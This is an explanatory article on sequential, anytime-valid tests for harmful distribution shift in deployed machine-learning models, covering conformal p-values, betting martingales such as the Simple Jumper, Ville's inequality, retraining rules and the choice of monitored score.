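# Sequential tests for harmful distribution shift, and how their alarms trigger recalibration

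## Why a calibrated model needs continuous testing

A distribution shift is any change, after a machine-learning model's calibration, in the process that produces the data. Many shifts do no damage. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error beyond a tolerance that the operator fixed in advance; otherwise it is benign. A sequential test for distribution shift is a statistical procedure that the operator runs alongside the deployed model. After each new case or small batch, the operator recalculates the strength of the evidence that something has changed since the last check of the model's error rate, and an alarm goes off if that evidence passes a fixed level.

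The methods combine conformal prediction, which turns a model's unproven confidence scores into a guarantee about its errors, with a branch of sequential statistics that measures evidence as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis. Their use is spreading beyond simple predictors. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies the betting approach to generative AI, and its tests include data from a hospital's AI scribe.

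### A classifier that may pass

Suppose a classifier gives each case a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is above a threshold, the classifier returns the label as its answer. Otherwise the case goes to a person. Statisticians call this selective classification. The operator wants no more than 10% of the classifier's answers to be wrong, and sets the threshold using a calibration set of 1,000 labelled cases that were not used in training.

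The operator cannot simply set the threshold at 0.9, because labels given with 0.9 confidence may not be right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by using only the order of scores computed from the model's probabilities. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the basic method step by step. Each calibration case gets a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. The operator sorts the 1,000 scores and takes the 901st smallest as the cut-off. For a new case, the method lists every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off, and this list contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%.

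To prove this, we rank the new case's score together with the 1,000 old ones. If the new case is statistically indistinguishable from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the order, so the chance that it falls in the first 901 is 901/1,001, slightly over 90%. This holds even if the model is poor and the distribution of the data is unknown.

The relevant property is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so is a shuffled dataset, even though its entries are not independent. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retrain or not retrain* that exchangeability is nearly the same as independent sampling from one distribution for infinite sequences, since an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences of independent draws.

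The classifier in the running example gives one label or abstains, so a list of labels is still unsuitable. Each abstention counts as "missing" the truth, so a bound on misses limits errors and abstentions together, a difficulty that *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) explains. Another difficulty is that the simplest conformal proofs for controlling an error rate assume that raising the threshold never increases the share of wrong answers. Raising it usually lowers that share, but can increase it if the answers that drop out happen to be right.

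The running example therefore needs a different rule, which is to choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the answers on the calibration set are wrong. If the classifier answers 700 of the 1,000 cases at a threshold of 0.80 and gets 70 wrong, and every lower threshold gives a worse rate, then the threshold is 0.80. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves how reliable this rule is, again assuming exchangeability. Suppose we pool the 1,000 calibration cases with the new one, leave out each of the 1,001 in turn, set the threshold on the rest, and score the answer on the case left out. Because the new case is exchangeable with the others, its expected loss equals the average over all 1,001. If dropping one case from the pool hardly changes the result, the error rate among answers stays close to 10%.

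On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos used 1,000 calibration images and estimated the necessary correction at 0.006. The uncorrected rule gave an accuracy just below 90%. An operator who wants a stronger guarantee can use the method of *Learn then Test* (2021), which puts an upper confidence limit on the error at each candidate threshold. The error then stays within 10% for all but a small share of possible calibration sets, with the size of that share set by the operator, but the classifier answers fewer cases.

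The guarantees for the list of labels and the lowest-threshold rule are weaker because they hold only on average over possible calibration sets. For the basic list-of-labels method, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that a calibration set of 1,000 examples typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. An operator should expect to be a percentage point or two off target from the first day, even without any shift.

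### How the guarantee lapses

Once the process that produces the cases changes, a new case is no longer interchangeable with the 1,000 calibration cases, because its place at the end of the sequence now indicates which process it came from. The counting argument requires the cases to be interchangeable, so it no longer applies. A larger calibration set from the old process would not help.

Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but a given input still goes with the same labels as before. In a concept shift, the label that goes with a given input changes. In a label shift, the frequency of each class changes, but the cases within each class look the same as before. Real changes often fit none of these categories. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas,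 2022) gives the example of medical diagnosis in a flu season, when the disease becomes more common and mutations or partly effective vaccines may also alter its symptoms.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a benign and a harmful shift for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patient records. In the first, the patients become somewhat younger. This covariate shift calls for no action, because young adults were well represented in the training data and their risk is easier to predict. In the second, a new microbial strain is especially severe in children. This is a concept shift, because the same child's record now goes with a different risk. The model's predictions are therefore wrong, and nothing in the record reveals the error.

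Covariate shifts can also be harmful. In an example adapted from an extreme case in Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of the answers concern group A and are always right, and the other 10% concern group B and are always wrong. The overall error is 10%, as promised. If group B's share grows to 30%, the error triples, even though no label has changed for any input.

### Why one cannot just keep checking

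Labelling some of the new cases every day and running an ordinary test for a rise in error makes a false alarm increasingly likely, even when nothing has changed. At the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is one in twenty if the tester fixes the sample size beforehand and tests the sample only once. With a fresh, independent sample each day, the chance of at least one false alarm passes one half after 14 days, and after a year a false alarm is practically certain.

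Adding each day's data to a growing pool slows the buildup of false alarms, because successive tests share most of their data, but does not stop it. The average fluctuates even when the process is unchanged, and someone who keeps testing will eventually see it cross any threshold meant for a single test. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice back to the 1940s. The statistician Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The warnings had little effect. The paper cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

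Podkopaev and Ramdas measured the problem by simulating flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. From the flips so far, they computed a lower bound on that probability at a nominal level of 0.1, meaning that the bound should end up above 0.6 in at most 10% of runs. If heads stands for a wrong answer, a bound above the true rate is a false alarm. They compared two bounds. The first, the textbook normal approximation, subtracts about 1.28 standard errors from the sample average. After 100 flips this margin is roughly 0.06, so an average above 0.66 produces a false alarm. The second comes from the betting method explained in the next part of this section.

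Both bounds kept to the 10% limit when checked once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. They were then recomputed as the flips came in, over 1,000 sequences of 1,000 flips, and each bound's false-alarm rate was the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at any point so far. The normal approximation's rate soon exceeded 10%, while the betting bound's stayed within the limit.

The standard repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% among the looks. Because monitoring has no end date, the shares must keep shrinking so that they add up to 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two schemes with a look every 25 flips. One halves the share at each look, and the other makes the share of look number i proportional to 1/i², which falls more slowly. Both limit false alarms but greatly reduce power, the ability to detect a real change. By the fortieth look, after 1,000 flips,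 the halving scheme allows a false-alarm probability of only about one in eleven trillion. The normal approximation then has to subtract about 0.11 from the sample average, compared with 0.06 under the slower scheme and 0.02 with no correction. Under halving, more data do not reduce this margin, because the multiplier grows as fast as the standard error shrinks.

The betting bound was tighter than both corrected bounds at every sample size tested, even when the slower scheme was recomputed after every flip. The Bonferroni correction is so conservative because it counts each look as a separate chance of error, although successive looks share nearly all their data.

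Drift detectors that engineers already use can also raise frequent false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, ran the seven detectors in the Python library river, at their default settings, on 10,000 simulated streams that each began with 2,500 observations without any change. Four of the seven raised a false alarm in more than 90% of the streams. Farran's own betting-based monitor, which guarantees a rate of at most 5%, did so in 3.8%. Tuning would probably improve the worst of these figures, and one detector, ADWIN, did better than the betting monitor, with 0.9% false alarms and a shorter delay after real changes. But the 0.9% applies only to this benchmark and stream length. ADWIN's guarantee covers a single window of data, so it does not limit the false alarm rate for a stream that runs for years.

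### Betting against a hypothesis

The alternative starts from a betting game. A bettor has 1 unit of money and doubts a null hypothesis, say that each of the classifier's answers has a 10% chance of being wrong. Before learning whether the next answer is right, the bettor buys a ticket whose payout depends on the outcome. The price is fair under the null hypothesis, meaning that it equals the ticket's expected payout if the hypothesis is true.

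One such ticket pays 2 per unit staked if the answer is wrong and 8/9 if it is right. Under the null hypothesis, the expected payout is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. The bettor stakes all their current wealth on each ticket, so their wealth is the product of the payouts so far. If 10% of answers really are wrong, the bettor typically has about 0.025 units left after 100 answers. If 20% are wrong, the wealth tends to grow, reaching 20 units after roughly 70 answers.

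The payouts 2 and 8/9 are the ratios 0.2/0.1 and 0.8/0.9. Each is the probability of an outcome if the error is 20%, divided by its probability if the error is 10%. Ramdas and colleagues explain that this likelihood ratio is the best bet when the suspected alternative is correct, in that it makes the expected logarithm of the wealth grow fastest. A bad guess at the alternative cannot make false alarms more likely, because the game is still fair, but it can make the bettor miss a real change. For example, if 12% of answers are wrong, the null hypothesis of 10% is false, yet the wealth of a bettor who keeps buying the ticket above tends to shrink towards zero. The bettor must also avoid any ticket that may pay nothing, because wealth can never recover from zero.

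A test martingale is the wealth of a bettor in such a game. Formally, it is a process M that starts at M(0) = 1, never becomes negative, and under the null hypothesis satisfies

E[M(t) | everything seen before t] = M(t − 1).

On average, the next bet leaves the wealth unchanged. If "at most" replaces the equals sign, the process is a test supermartingale, and the bettor breaks even or loses on average. The ticket above is an example once the null hypothesis widens to "the chance of a wrong answer is at most 10%". If the true chance is 5%, the expected payout is only about 0.94.

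A wide hypothesis like this contains many distributions, and sometimes no single game is both fair under all of them and capable of making money. An e-process is a more general tool. It is a nonnegative process whose expected value, under every distribution in the null hypothesis, is at most 1 at any stopping time, meaning a time chosen by a rule that uses only what has happened so far. It is like the wealth of a bettor who plays one game against each distribution simultaneously and reports only the worst result.

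### Ville's inequality

Large wealth is evidence against the null hypothesis, and a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 settles how large it has to be. For a test martingale M and any number c greater than 1, if the null hypothesis is true,

P(M(t) ≥ c for some t) ≤ 1/c.

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the intuitive example of a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most one half.

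To prove the bound, suppose the bettor leaves the table as soon as the wealth reaches c, or after round N otherwise. No rule for leaving can turn fair bets into profitable ones, so the expected wealth on leaving is 1. Let p be the probability that the wealth reaches c within N rounds. In those cases the bettor leaves with at least c, and in all others with at least zero, so the expected wealth on leaving is at least c × p. Therefore c × p ≤ 1, so p ≤ 1/c. This bound does not depend on N, so it holds however long the game goes on. For supermartingales and e-processes, the expected wealth on leaving is at most 1, and the same proof works.

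An operator who wants a false-alarm probability of at most 5% therefore raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20; for 1%, the threshold is 100. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid because it holds even if the operator looks after every case, stops for any reason and starts looking again. The operator doesn't need a Bonferroni correction to divide the 5% among the looks, since the 5% covers all of them together.

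The bound can be loose because wealth usually jumps past c instead of landing on it. Ramdas and colleagues regard this as a minor effect in practice. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), however, derives levels lower than the standard one for operators who can commit to a last day of monitoring. With these levels, the guarantee may fail if they continue past that day.

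The betting bound in the coin-flip simulation comes from the same inequality. A bettor plays a separate game against each candidate value of the coin's probability. Because the nominal level is 1/10, the bound rules out the low values against which the bettor has made at least 10 units. A series of bounds that all hold at once in this way is called a confidence sequence.

### Two alarms

To build a monitor, an operator has to decide which hypothesis to bet against, and the literature offers two main choices.

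Vovk and colleagues bet against exchangeability. Their alarm means that new cases no longer look like a continuation of the calibration set. A bettor who sees the full data cannot make money betting against exchangeability, so they let the bettor see only how each new score ranks among the earlier ones. They propose retraining the model when the alarm goes off. With an alarm level of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

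Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such an alarm also goes off for harmless changes. Their null hypothesis is that the model's current error is no higher than its error on the original data plus the tolerance, so their alarm signals that the error has risen by more than the tolerance. In the sepsis example, the arrival of younger patients might well set off the first alarm but should not set off the second. However, testing for the new strain with the second alarm requires true labels, meaning whether the patient developed sepsis, for at least some of the new cases. The first alarm can run on the inputs alone, as soon as they arrive, if the operator chooses a score that ignores the labels, but it would then miss the new strain for as long as the children's records looked the same as before.

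## Testing whether new data still resemble the calibration data

Conformal prediction lets an operator bet against exchangeability at known odds, even when the distribution of the data is unknown. The operator scores each new case, ranks the score among the earlier ones, and converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1, called the conformal p-value. These p-values are spread evenly if the data are exchangeable, so the operator bets that they are spread unevenly. The operator's wealth from these bets is a conformal test martingale.

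### From a case to a p-value

For the running example we can keep the calibration score, one minus the model's probability for the true label, so high scores are strange. The 1,000 calibration scores start off the comparison set, and each new case joins it once its label arrives. If the newest case is number n, counting the calibration cases, its p-value is

p = (number of scores higher than the new one + θ × number of scores equal to it) / n.

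The new score counts as equal to itself, and θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Suppose n = 1,001 for the first new case, with 39 calibration scores higher than its score and none equal to it. If θ is 0.6, the p-value is 39.6/1,001, or about 0.04. A small p-value therefore means the case looks stranger than nearly all the others. The random θ breaks ties and fills the gaps between the possible ranks.

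### Why the p-values are uniform and independent

If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform, so each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Uniformity follows from the counting argument that justified the calibration and from θ, which spreads the p-value evenly across the interval corresponding to the new score's rank.

Independence is more surprising, because consecutive p-values are computed from almost the same comparison set. The proof works backwards from the last score. Suppose we know which N scores occurred but not their order. Every order is equally likely, so the last score could equally well be any of the N, and the last p-value is uniform. Now suppose we also learn which score came last. The remaining N − 1 are still in random order, so the second-to-last p-value is uniform too, whatever the last one was. Repeating this step back to the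 first case shows that each p-value is uniform regardless of all the later ones, so they are all independent.

The argument holds only if each p-value does not depend on the order of the cases before it. A score from a model trained on separate data and then kept fixed meets this condition.

The bettor can use only the p-values, and a useful game against exchangeability also seems to need the randomness in θ, as Vovk (2019) notes in *Testing randomness*. The restriction to p-values matters for stopping too. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) describes simulations on a stream of zeros and ones in which the bettor looked at the raw data and stopped at the first run of identical values of a given length. The average wealth on stopping was above 1, although the game was fair. An operator who only raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a fixed threshold is safe, because Ville's inequality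 bounds the probability of ever reaching it in a fair game. But the wealth at a moment chosen by looking at the raw data may overstate the evidence.

### The Simple Jumper

Any function that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1 can serve as a fair ticket, which pays f(p) per unit staked. Statisticians call it a betting function. Vovk and colleagues use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which has three tickets:

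f(p) = 1 + e(p − 0.5), with e = −1, 0 or 1.

The bet with e = −1 multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so it gains when the p-value p is below 0.5. The bet with e = 1 multiplies the stake by 0.5 + p, so it gains when p is above 0.5. The bet with e = 0 leaves the stake unchanged.

The bettor begins with a third of a unit in a separate pot for each ticket. Before each new p-value, the bettor takes 1% out of every pot and divides the proceeds equally among the three. Each pot is then multiplied by its ticket's payout. If C(e) is the money in a pot, C is the total and J = 0.01 is the switching rate, the update is

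C(e) ← [(1 − J) × C(e) + (J/3) × C] × [1 + e(p − 0.5)].

The transfers keep some money in the losing pots, so the bettor can change direction when the data start to favor a different pot. The table shows how the pots change over eight p-values, most of them small, as they might be after a shift.

| Case | p-value | Pot for e = −1 | Pot for e = 0 | Pot for e = 1 | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
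| Start | | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.558 | 0.333 | 0.161 | 1.053 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.807 | 0.334 | 0.090 | 1.230 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.722 | 0.334 | 0.102 | 1.159 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.935 | 0.335 | 0.073 | 1.343 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.376 | 0.336 | 0.040 | 1.752 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 1.847 | 0.338 | 0.030 | 2.215 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 2.607 | 0.342 | 0.021 | 2.971 |

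(Rounding makes some rows differ from their totals by 0.001.)

The first p-value never changes the total, because the two opposite bets are equal and cancel out. Transfers then bring the pots to 0.4653, 0.3333 and 0.2013 before the second p-value, 0.30, multiplies them by 1.2, 1 and 0.8, for a total of 1.053. By the eighth case the total has nearly tripled, which is weak evidence of a shift, because the total reaches that level at some point in up to a third of runs even when the data have not shifted.

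No ticket pays more than 1.5 times its stake, and transfers between tickets don't change the total, so wealth grows at most 1.5-fold per observation. Because only a third of the money starts on the winning ticket, an alarm at 100 takes at least 15 observations, even if every p-value is 0. This makes the Simple Jumper slow to detect a drastic change, but it also means a few unusual observations cannot trigger an alarm.

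### Power bets and plug-in bets

The earliest bets had no such cap. According to Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman described the first online test of exchangeability in 2003. Unusual cases get small p-values, so they designed bets that pay when too many small ones turn up. The basic ticket is

f(p) = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1,

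and the wealth from buying it repeatedly is a power martingale. With κ = 0.5, the ticket pays 3.5 at p = 0.02 and 15.8 at p = 0.001, so two cases of the latter kind in a row take the bettor from 1 to 250. It loses money whenever p is above 0.25. On the eight p-values in the table, it would turn 1 unit into about 18.8.

The weakness of a fixed κ is the cost of waiting. With κ = 0.5, the bettor typically loses about 18% of the money per observation while nothing is wrong. The simple mixture avoids having to choose κ by splitting the initial unit evenly over all values between 0 and 1 and adding up the results:

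wealth after n cases = ∫₀¹ [κ × p(1)^(κ − 1)] × … × [κ × p(n)^(κ − 1)] dκ.

On the eight p-values it reaches about 7.9. In quiet periods it loses far less than a power martingale with κ = 0.5, because bets with κ near 1 are very small. Vovk tested it on 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, a dataset already known not to be exchangeable in its original order, and the final wealth was 2.18 × 10¹⁰. A more elaborate strategy, which can change κ along the way and skip betting in some rounds, reached 4.71 × 10¹⁸. On the same digits in shuffled order, it ended at 0.014.

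The Simple Jumper responds to shifts in the mean of the p-values in either direction. If their spread is about as wide as under exchangeability, its bets of e = −1 and e = 1 gain only when the mean is more than about 0.045 away from 0.5. Power bets respond only to an excess of small p-values, and they gain when the average of −log p is sufficiently above 1, its value under exchangeability. In the running example, large p-values mean that the model is giving the true label more probability than it used to. The Simple Jumper will eventually raise an alarm over this improvement, but a power martingale will not.

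A change can also leave the mean where it was. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, drew p-values from the Beta(0.3, 0.3) distribution, which piles them up near 0 and near 1 but has a mean of exactly 0.5. The Simple Jumper lost money on them. (This version had five tickets instead of three, with half-sized bets added.) Power bets would do well here, since the gains near 0 outweigh the losses near 1; with κ = 0.5, wealth would typically grow by a third per observation. Hallberg Szabadváry instead replaces the straight-line tickets with curved ones,

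f(p) = 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1),

which for ε = 0.5 pay 1.5 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle. On the same p-values, wealth from these tickets grew exponentially. They would do badly against a plain change in the mean, so Hallberg Szabadváry recommends combining both kinds.

Fedorova and colleagues had already proposed a more general solution, the plug-in martingale, in which the bettor bases each ticket on the p-values seen so far. The best ticket in the long run is the true density of the p-values, for the same reason that the likelihood ratio is the best bet in the coin-flip game. Vovk's version sorts past p-values into ten bins, each starting with ten imaginary p-values. Suppose 100 real p-values have arrived and 30 of them are in the lowest bin. Counting the imaginary ones, that bin holds 40 p-values and the average bin holds 20, so the next ticket pays 2 if the next p-value lands in the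 lowest bin.

Vovk applied this to records of 740 absences at a Brazilian courier company. The wealth ended at 100.5 in the original order and at 0.008 after shuffling. The evidence did not appear before about the 650th absence in any of the variants Vovk tried. A plug-in bettor can bet on a pattern only after it has appeared in the data, and earlier data dilute a pattern that began recently.

### From a test to a retraining rule

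The early versions also required a lot of computation, because every new case could change the scores of all the previous ones. In *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) compute scores against a fixed training set, so each case needs scoring only once. The p-value is still based on the new score's rank among all those seen so far. In their simulations, this version detected changes about as fast as the original.

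They also compared bets using data from a normal distribution whose mean moved from 0 to 1 after 200 observations. They scored each observation by its distance from its nearest neighbours in the training set, and set the alarm level for each bet so that 5% of runs gave a false alarm before the change. A crude bet that pays 1.5 when p is below 0.5 and 0.5 when it is above needed 31 observations on average to detect the change. A plug-in bet based on the last 100 p-values needed 54, and a bet whose density they had learned beforehand from an example of a similar change needed 29.

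The slowest bet, despite its theoretical appeal, was a mixture of power tickets, which took 245 observations. Unlike the simple mixture above, which averages the wealth at the end, it averages the tickets before each bet, so it never adapts. Its payout falls below 1 once p exceeds about 0.17, and many p-values are still above that under a moderate shift.

In 2021, Vovk and colleagues turned the test into a rule for when to retrain. They split the training data into three folds, train a model on each pair, and use the remaining fold as its calibration set. This gives three martingales, which all continue on the new data. If the operator retrains as soon as any of them reaches 100, the probability of ever retraining needlessly is at most 3%. Their final proposal is to wait until two of the three reach 100. The expected number of false alarms is at most 0.03, and needless retraining now requires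 two false alarms, so its probability is at most 1.5%. They tested the scheme on models trained to rate white wines and then given red ones.

### How evidence fades

A bettor loses money during quiet periods and has to win it back after a change. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Simple Jumper on a million uniform p-values, and the median final wealth was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, a fall by a factor of about 50 for every thousand cases. To reach a wealth of 100 after that, the bettor would need at least 9,780 more cases, all as strange as possible. In the 2021 scheme, the bettors start on the calibration cases, so they lose some money before deployment. An operator can avoid this by starting the bets at the first new case, since the later p-values are independent and uniform whether or not anyone bet on the earlier ones.

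Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay can grow in proportion to the quiet period. In one of their examples, with the same ticket throughout, the delay is almost certain to be at least 9% of a long quiet period, or 9,000 cases after 100,000. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests dividing the money among five jumpers with switching rates from 0.0001 to 1. The jumper with rate 1 always holds what it started with, so the total never falls below a fifth of a unit. This floor helps little, because that jumper can never win. The slowest switcher helps more, because it keeps about half the money in its e = 0 pot through 10,000 quiet cases. Alarm rules such as CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts address the problem by comparing current wealth with earlier, lower values.

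After a change, the evidence fades in another way. Every shifted case joins the comparison set, and the next one looks less strange beside it. Suppose that shifted cases have an average p-value of 0.43 when ranked against the 1,000 calibration cases alone. Ranked against one another, they average 0.5. After m of them have arrived, the calibration cases make up a share w = 1,000/(1,000 + m) of the comparison set, so the mean p-value is roughly

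0.43 × w + 0.5 × (1 − w) = 0.5 − 0.07 × w.

It starts at 0.43 and rises to 0.455 after about 550 shifted cases. After that, the bet on small p-values loses money on average, even though the data still differ from the calibration set as much as before. If no alarm has gone off by then, it probably never will. Under a drastic shift, such as one in which every new case scores higher than all 1,000 calibration cases, the bet keeps making money on average for more than 10,000 cases, and the alarm goes off long before that.

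Vovk and colleagues call this "decay" and saw it in one of their three folds, where growth stopped about 900 cases into the new data. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas treat it as a limit on what such tests can achieve. They prove an impossibility theorem for the case where the change comes at a fixed time and the stream goes on, so that the old data become a negligible fraction of the whole. Their guarantees of fast detection therefore assume a long period before the change.

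A larger calibration set slows the fading. With 10,000 calibration cases, the mean in the example would take about 5,500 shifted cases to reach 0.455. The operator can also change the comparison set itself:

| Comparison set | After a lasting, abrupt shift | Under slow drift | Independent p-values under exchangeability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing: calibration cases and all later ones | Evidence grows, then fades | Old cases stay in the set, so drift can show | Yes |
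| Fixed: calibration cases only | Evidence keeps growing | Drift shows more clearly as it accumulates | No |
| Sliding: most recent cases only | Evidence stops once shifted cases fill the window | Recent cases resemble the new one, so drift is hard to see | No |

The fixed calibration set looks best in the middle columns, but the theorem that guarantees a fair game no longer applies when it is used. If the calibration scores happen to be a little low, every later p-value will tend to be a little small, and the bettor's wealth can grow large even without a shift.

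### Software

MAPIE, an open-source Python library for conformal prediction, offers a jumper and a plug-in martingale in its OnlineMartingaleTest class. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* demonstrates both on three simulated streams of 1,680 labelled cases each, with an alarm level of 20. The last 600 cases have a mild shift in one stream and a severe shift in another, while the third stream has no shift. The jumper raised its alarm about 190 cases into the mild shift and 66 cases into the severe one. The plug-in martingale was slower on both, taking about 410 and 170 cases, although the accompanying text says it often reacts faster to strong shifts. Neither raised a false alarm on the unshifted stream.

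The demonstration also includes an artificial stream that begins with 140 p-values of exactly 0.02. The jumper needed 11 of them, which matches the update rule above. The plug-in martingale needed 123, most likely because it has to estimate a density first. These are single runs, so they illustrate the methods but are not enough to rank them.

A second Python package, nonconform, is for anomaly detection, where the score usually comes from the inputs alone. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes version 1.0.2, which includes power, simple-mixture and Simple Jumper martingales, along with a restarting version that is more sensitive to late changes. The package reports the alarm, and the user decides how to respond.

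Its example code ranks each new case against a fixed calibration set and raises an alarm at a threshold of 100, but Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that the usual 1% limit on false alarms holds only if each bet is fair given the earlier p-values. They describe their own results with a fixed set as illustrative. An operator who wants this guarantee should add each new score to the comparison set after computing its p-value, and break ties at random. The Python package online-cp, which contains Hallberg Szabadváry's martingales, also supports this fully sequential approach.

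## Choosing the score the test watches

The limit on false alarms holds for any fixed score, but the choice of score determines which shifts the test can find and how fast. If an operator gave every case the same score, all the cases would tie and each p-value would just be the random number θ. The p-values would then carry no information about the data for the bettor to use, so the test would have no power to find a real shift.

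*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation to test whether a single run of an AI agent is heading for a wrong result. A second model, the verifier, rates each step of the run. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the ratings are, but a better verifier catches more of the failing runs.

The bets also have to suit the score. In the running example, the simplest score for an answered case is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so a high score is strange. With 10% of answers wrong, the wrong ones get p-values between 0 and 0.1 and the right ones get the rest. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the mean p-value falls only to 0.45, and the Simple Jumper's bet on small p-values gains only about 0.1% per answer. The ticket from the first betting game, which pays 2 for a wrong answer, would do far better, since a p-value below 0.1 means a wrong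 answer with this score.

### The Wine Quality experiment

Vovk and colleagues compared scores on a dataset of chemical measurements and quality ratings for 4,898 white wines and 1,599 reds. In each of 1,000 simulations, they trained a model on 1,000 white wines to predict the rating, used another 1,000 whites for calibration, and then switched to 1,000 reds. They used the Simple Jumper to place the bets.

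Most of the scores use the residual, which is the true rating minus the predicted one. Very high and very low signed residuals are both strange, while only high absolute residuals are. The random-forest rank is the share of the forest's 100 decision trees whose predictions are at or below the true rating, so very high and very low ranks are both strange. The last score doesn't use the rating. It measures how much a wine's chemistry differs from that of the nearest training wine, so only high scores are strange.

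The table gives the median number of red wines before the alarm under three rules. The plain rule raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 100. CUSUM raises it when the wealth has grown 10,000-fold from some earlier point, and Shiryaev–Roberts raises it when the sum of the growth since every earlier point reaches one million. The brackets show the range of the middle half of the simulations.

| Score | Plain rule | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
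|---|---|---|---|
| Signed residual, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 (42–67) |
| Signed residual, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 (52–80) |
| Signed residual, nearest neighbour | 92 | 93 | 86 (65–126) |
| Signed residual, support vector model | 156 | 156 | 142 (94–270) |
| Absolute residual, neural network | 88 | 88 | 81 (58–130) |
| Absolute residual, nearest neighbour | 192 | 188 | 172 (106–342) |
| Absolute residual, random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 (119–450) |
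| Absolute residual, support vector model | 720 | 721 | 562 (272–no alarm) |
| Random-forest rank | 199 | 196 | 177 (123–333) |
| Distance to nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 (25–29) |

The alarm rule made little difference here because the quiet period before the switch was short. The choice of score changed the median delay by a factor of about 20. With the support vector model's absolute residuals, at least a quarter of the simulations had no alarm among the 1,000 reds.

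Alarm speed differed between models partly because some lost more accuracy on red wine than others. The neural network lost the most, and its residuals gave the fastest alarms of the four models. This is convenient for an operator, because the largest loss of accuracy is detected soonest.

Signed residuals probably did better because each model tended to err in one direction on the reds. If normally distributed residuals all rise by half a standard deviation, the signed residuals have a mean p-value of 0.36 when ranked against the calibration scores, while the absolute ones have a mean of 0.46. The Simple Jumper martingale needs a mean below about 0.455 to grow, so it grows with the signed residuals and shrinks with the absolute ones. If the residuals instead double in size in both directions, the signed ones keep a mean p-value of 0.5 and the Simple Jumper misses the change, while the mean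 for the absolute ones drops to about 0.30. The better score therefore depends on how the model is likely to fail.

The distance score raised the alarm after 29 red wines, which is close to the fastest possible. The Simple Jumper's wealth typically falls to about 0.02 over 1,000 calibration wines with no shift, and from there it would take at least 22 reds to reach 100, even if every one were as strange as possible.

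The distance score is fast because it measures the chemistry directly, whether or not the chemistry matters for the prediction. It would have raised the alarm just as quickly if the models had rated red wines well. Vovk and colleagues note that scores based on labels don't raise an alarm when the model still predicts well under a moderate covariate shift, which is right because no retraining is needed. The distance score also misses any concept shift that doesn't change the inputs. The experiment can't show how often the score would raise an alarm over a harmless shift, because the switch to red wine did make the models' predictions worse. The WATCH method reduces alarms over harmless shifts by reweighting the calibration cases to allow for a mild covariate shift.

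### Images and text

For images, a common choice is a score based on the classifier's output, such as the entropy of its predicted probabilities. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its confidence over many labels, which is treated as a sign that the image is unusual. Entropy can be computed without knowing the true labels, but it fails as a warning when the classifier is confidently wrong about new images, because its entropy is then low.

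*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses fixed scores of this kind. It ranks each new score against a fixed calibration set and restores the false-alarm guarantee with a correction from earlier work. The correction applies a penalty to every bet, large enough to cover the error in the calibration ranks. With 1,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence in the correction, the simplest version of the penalty cancels any gain unless the mean p-value differs from 0.5 by more than 0.043.

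Their own method starts a new bettor at every step, each with a share of the initial money that it keeps in cash until its turn. The bettor who starts just after the shift has lost nothing in the quiet period before it, so the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of that period's length. On simulated data and artificially corrupted photographs, after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet cases, the method found shifts two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales.

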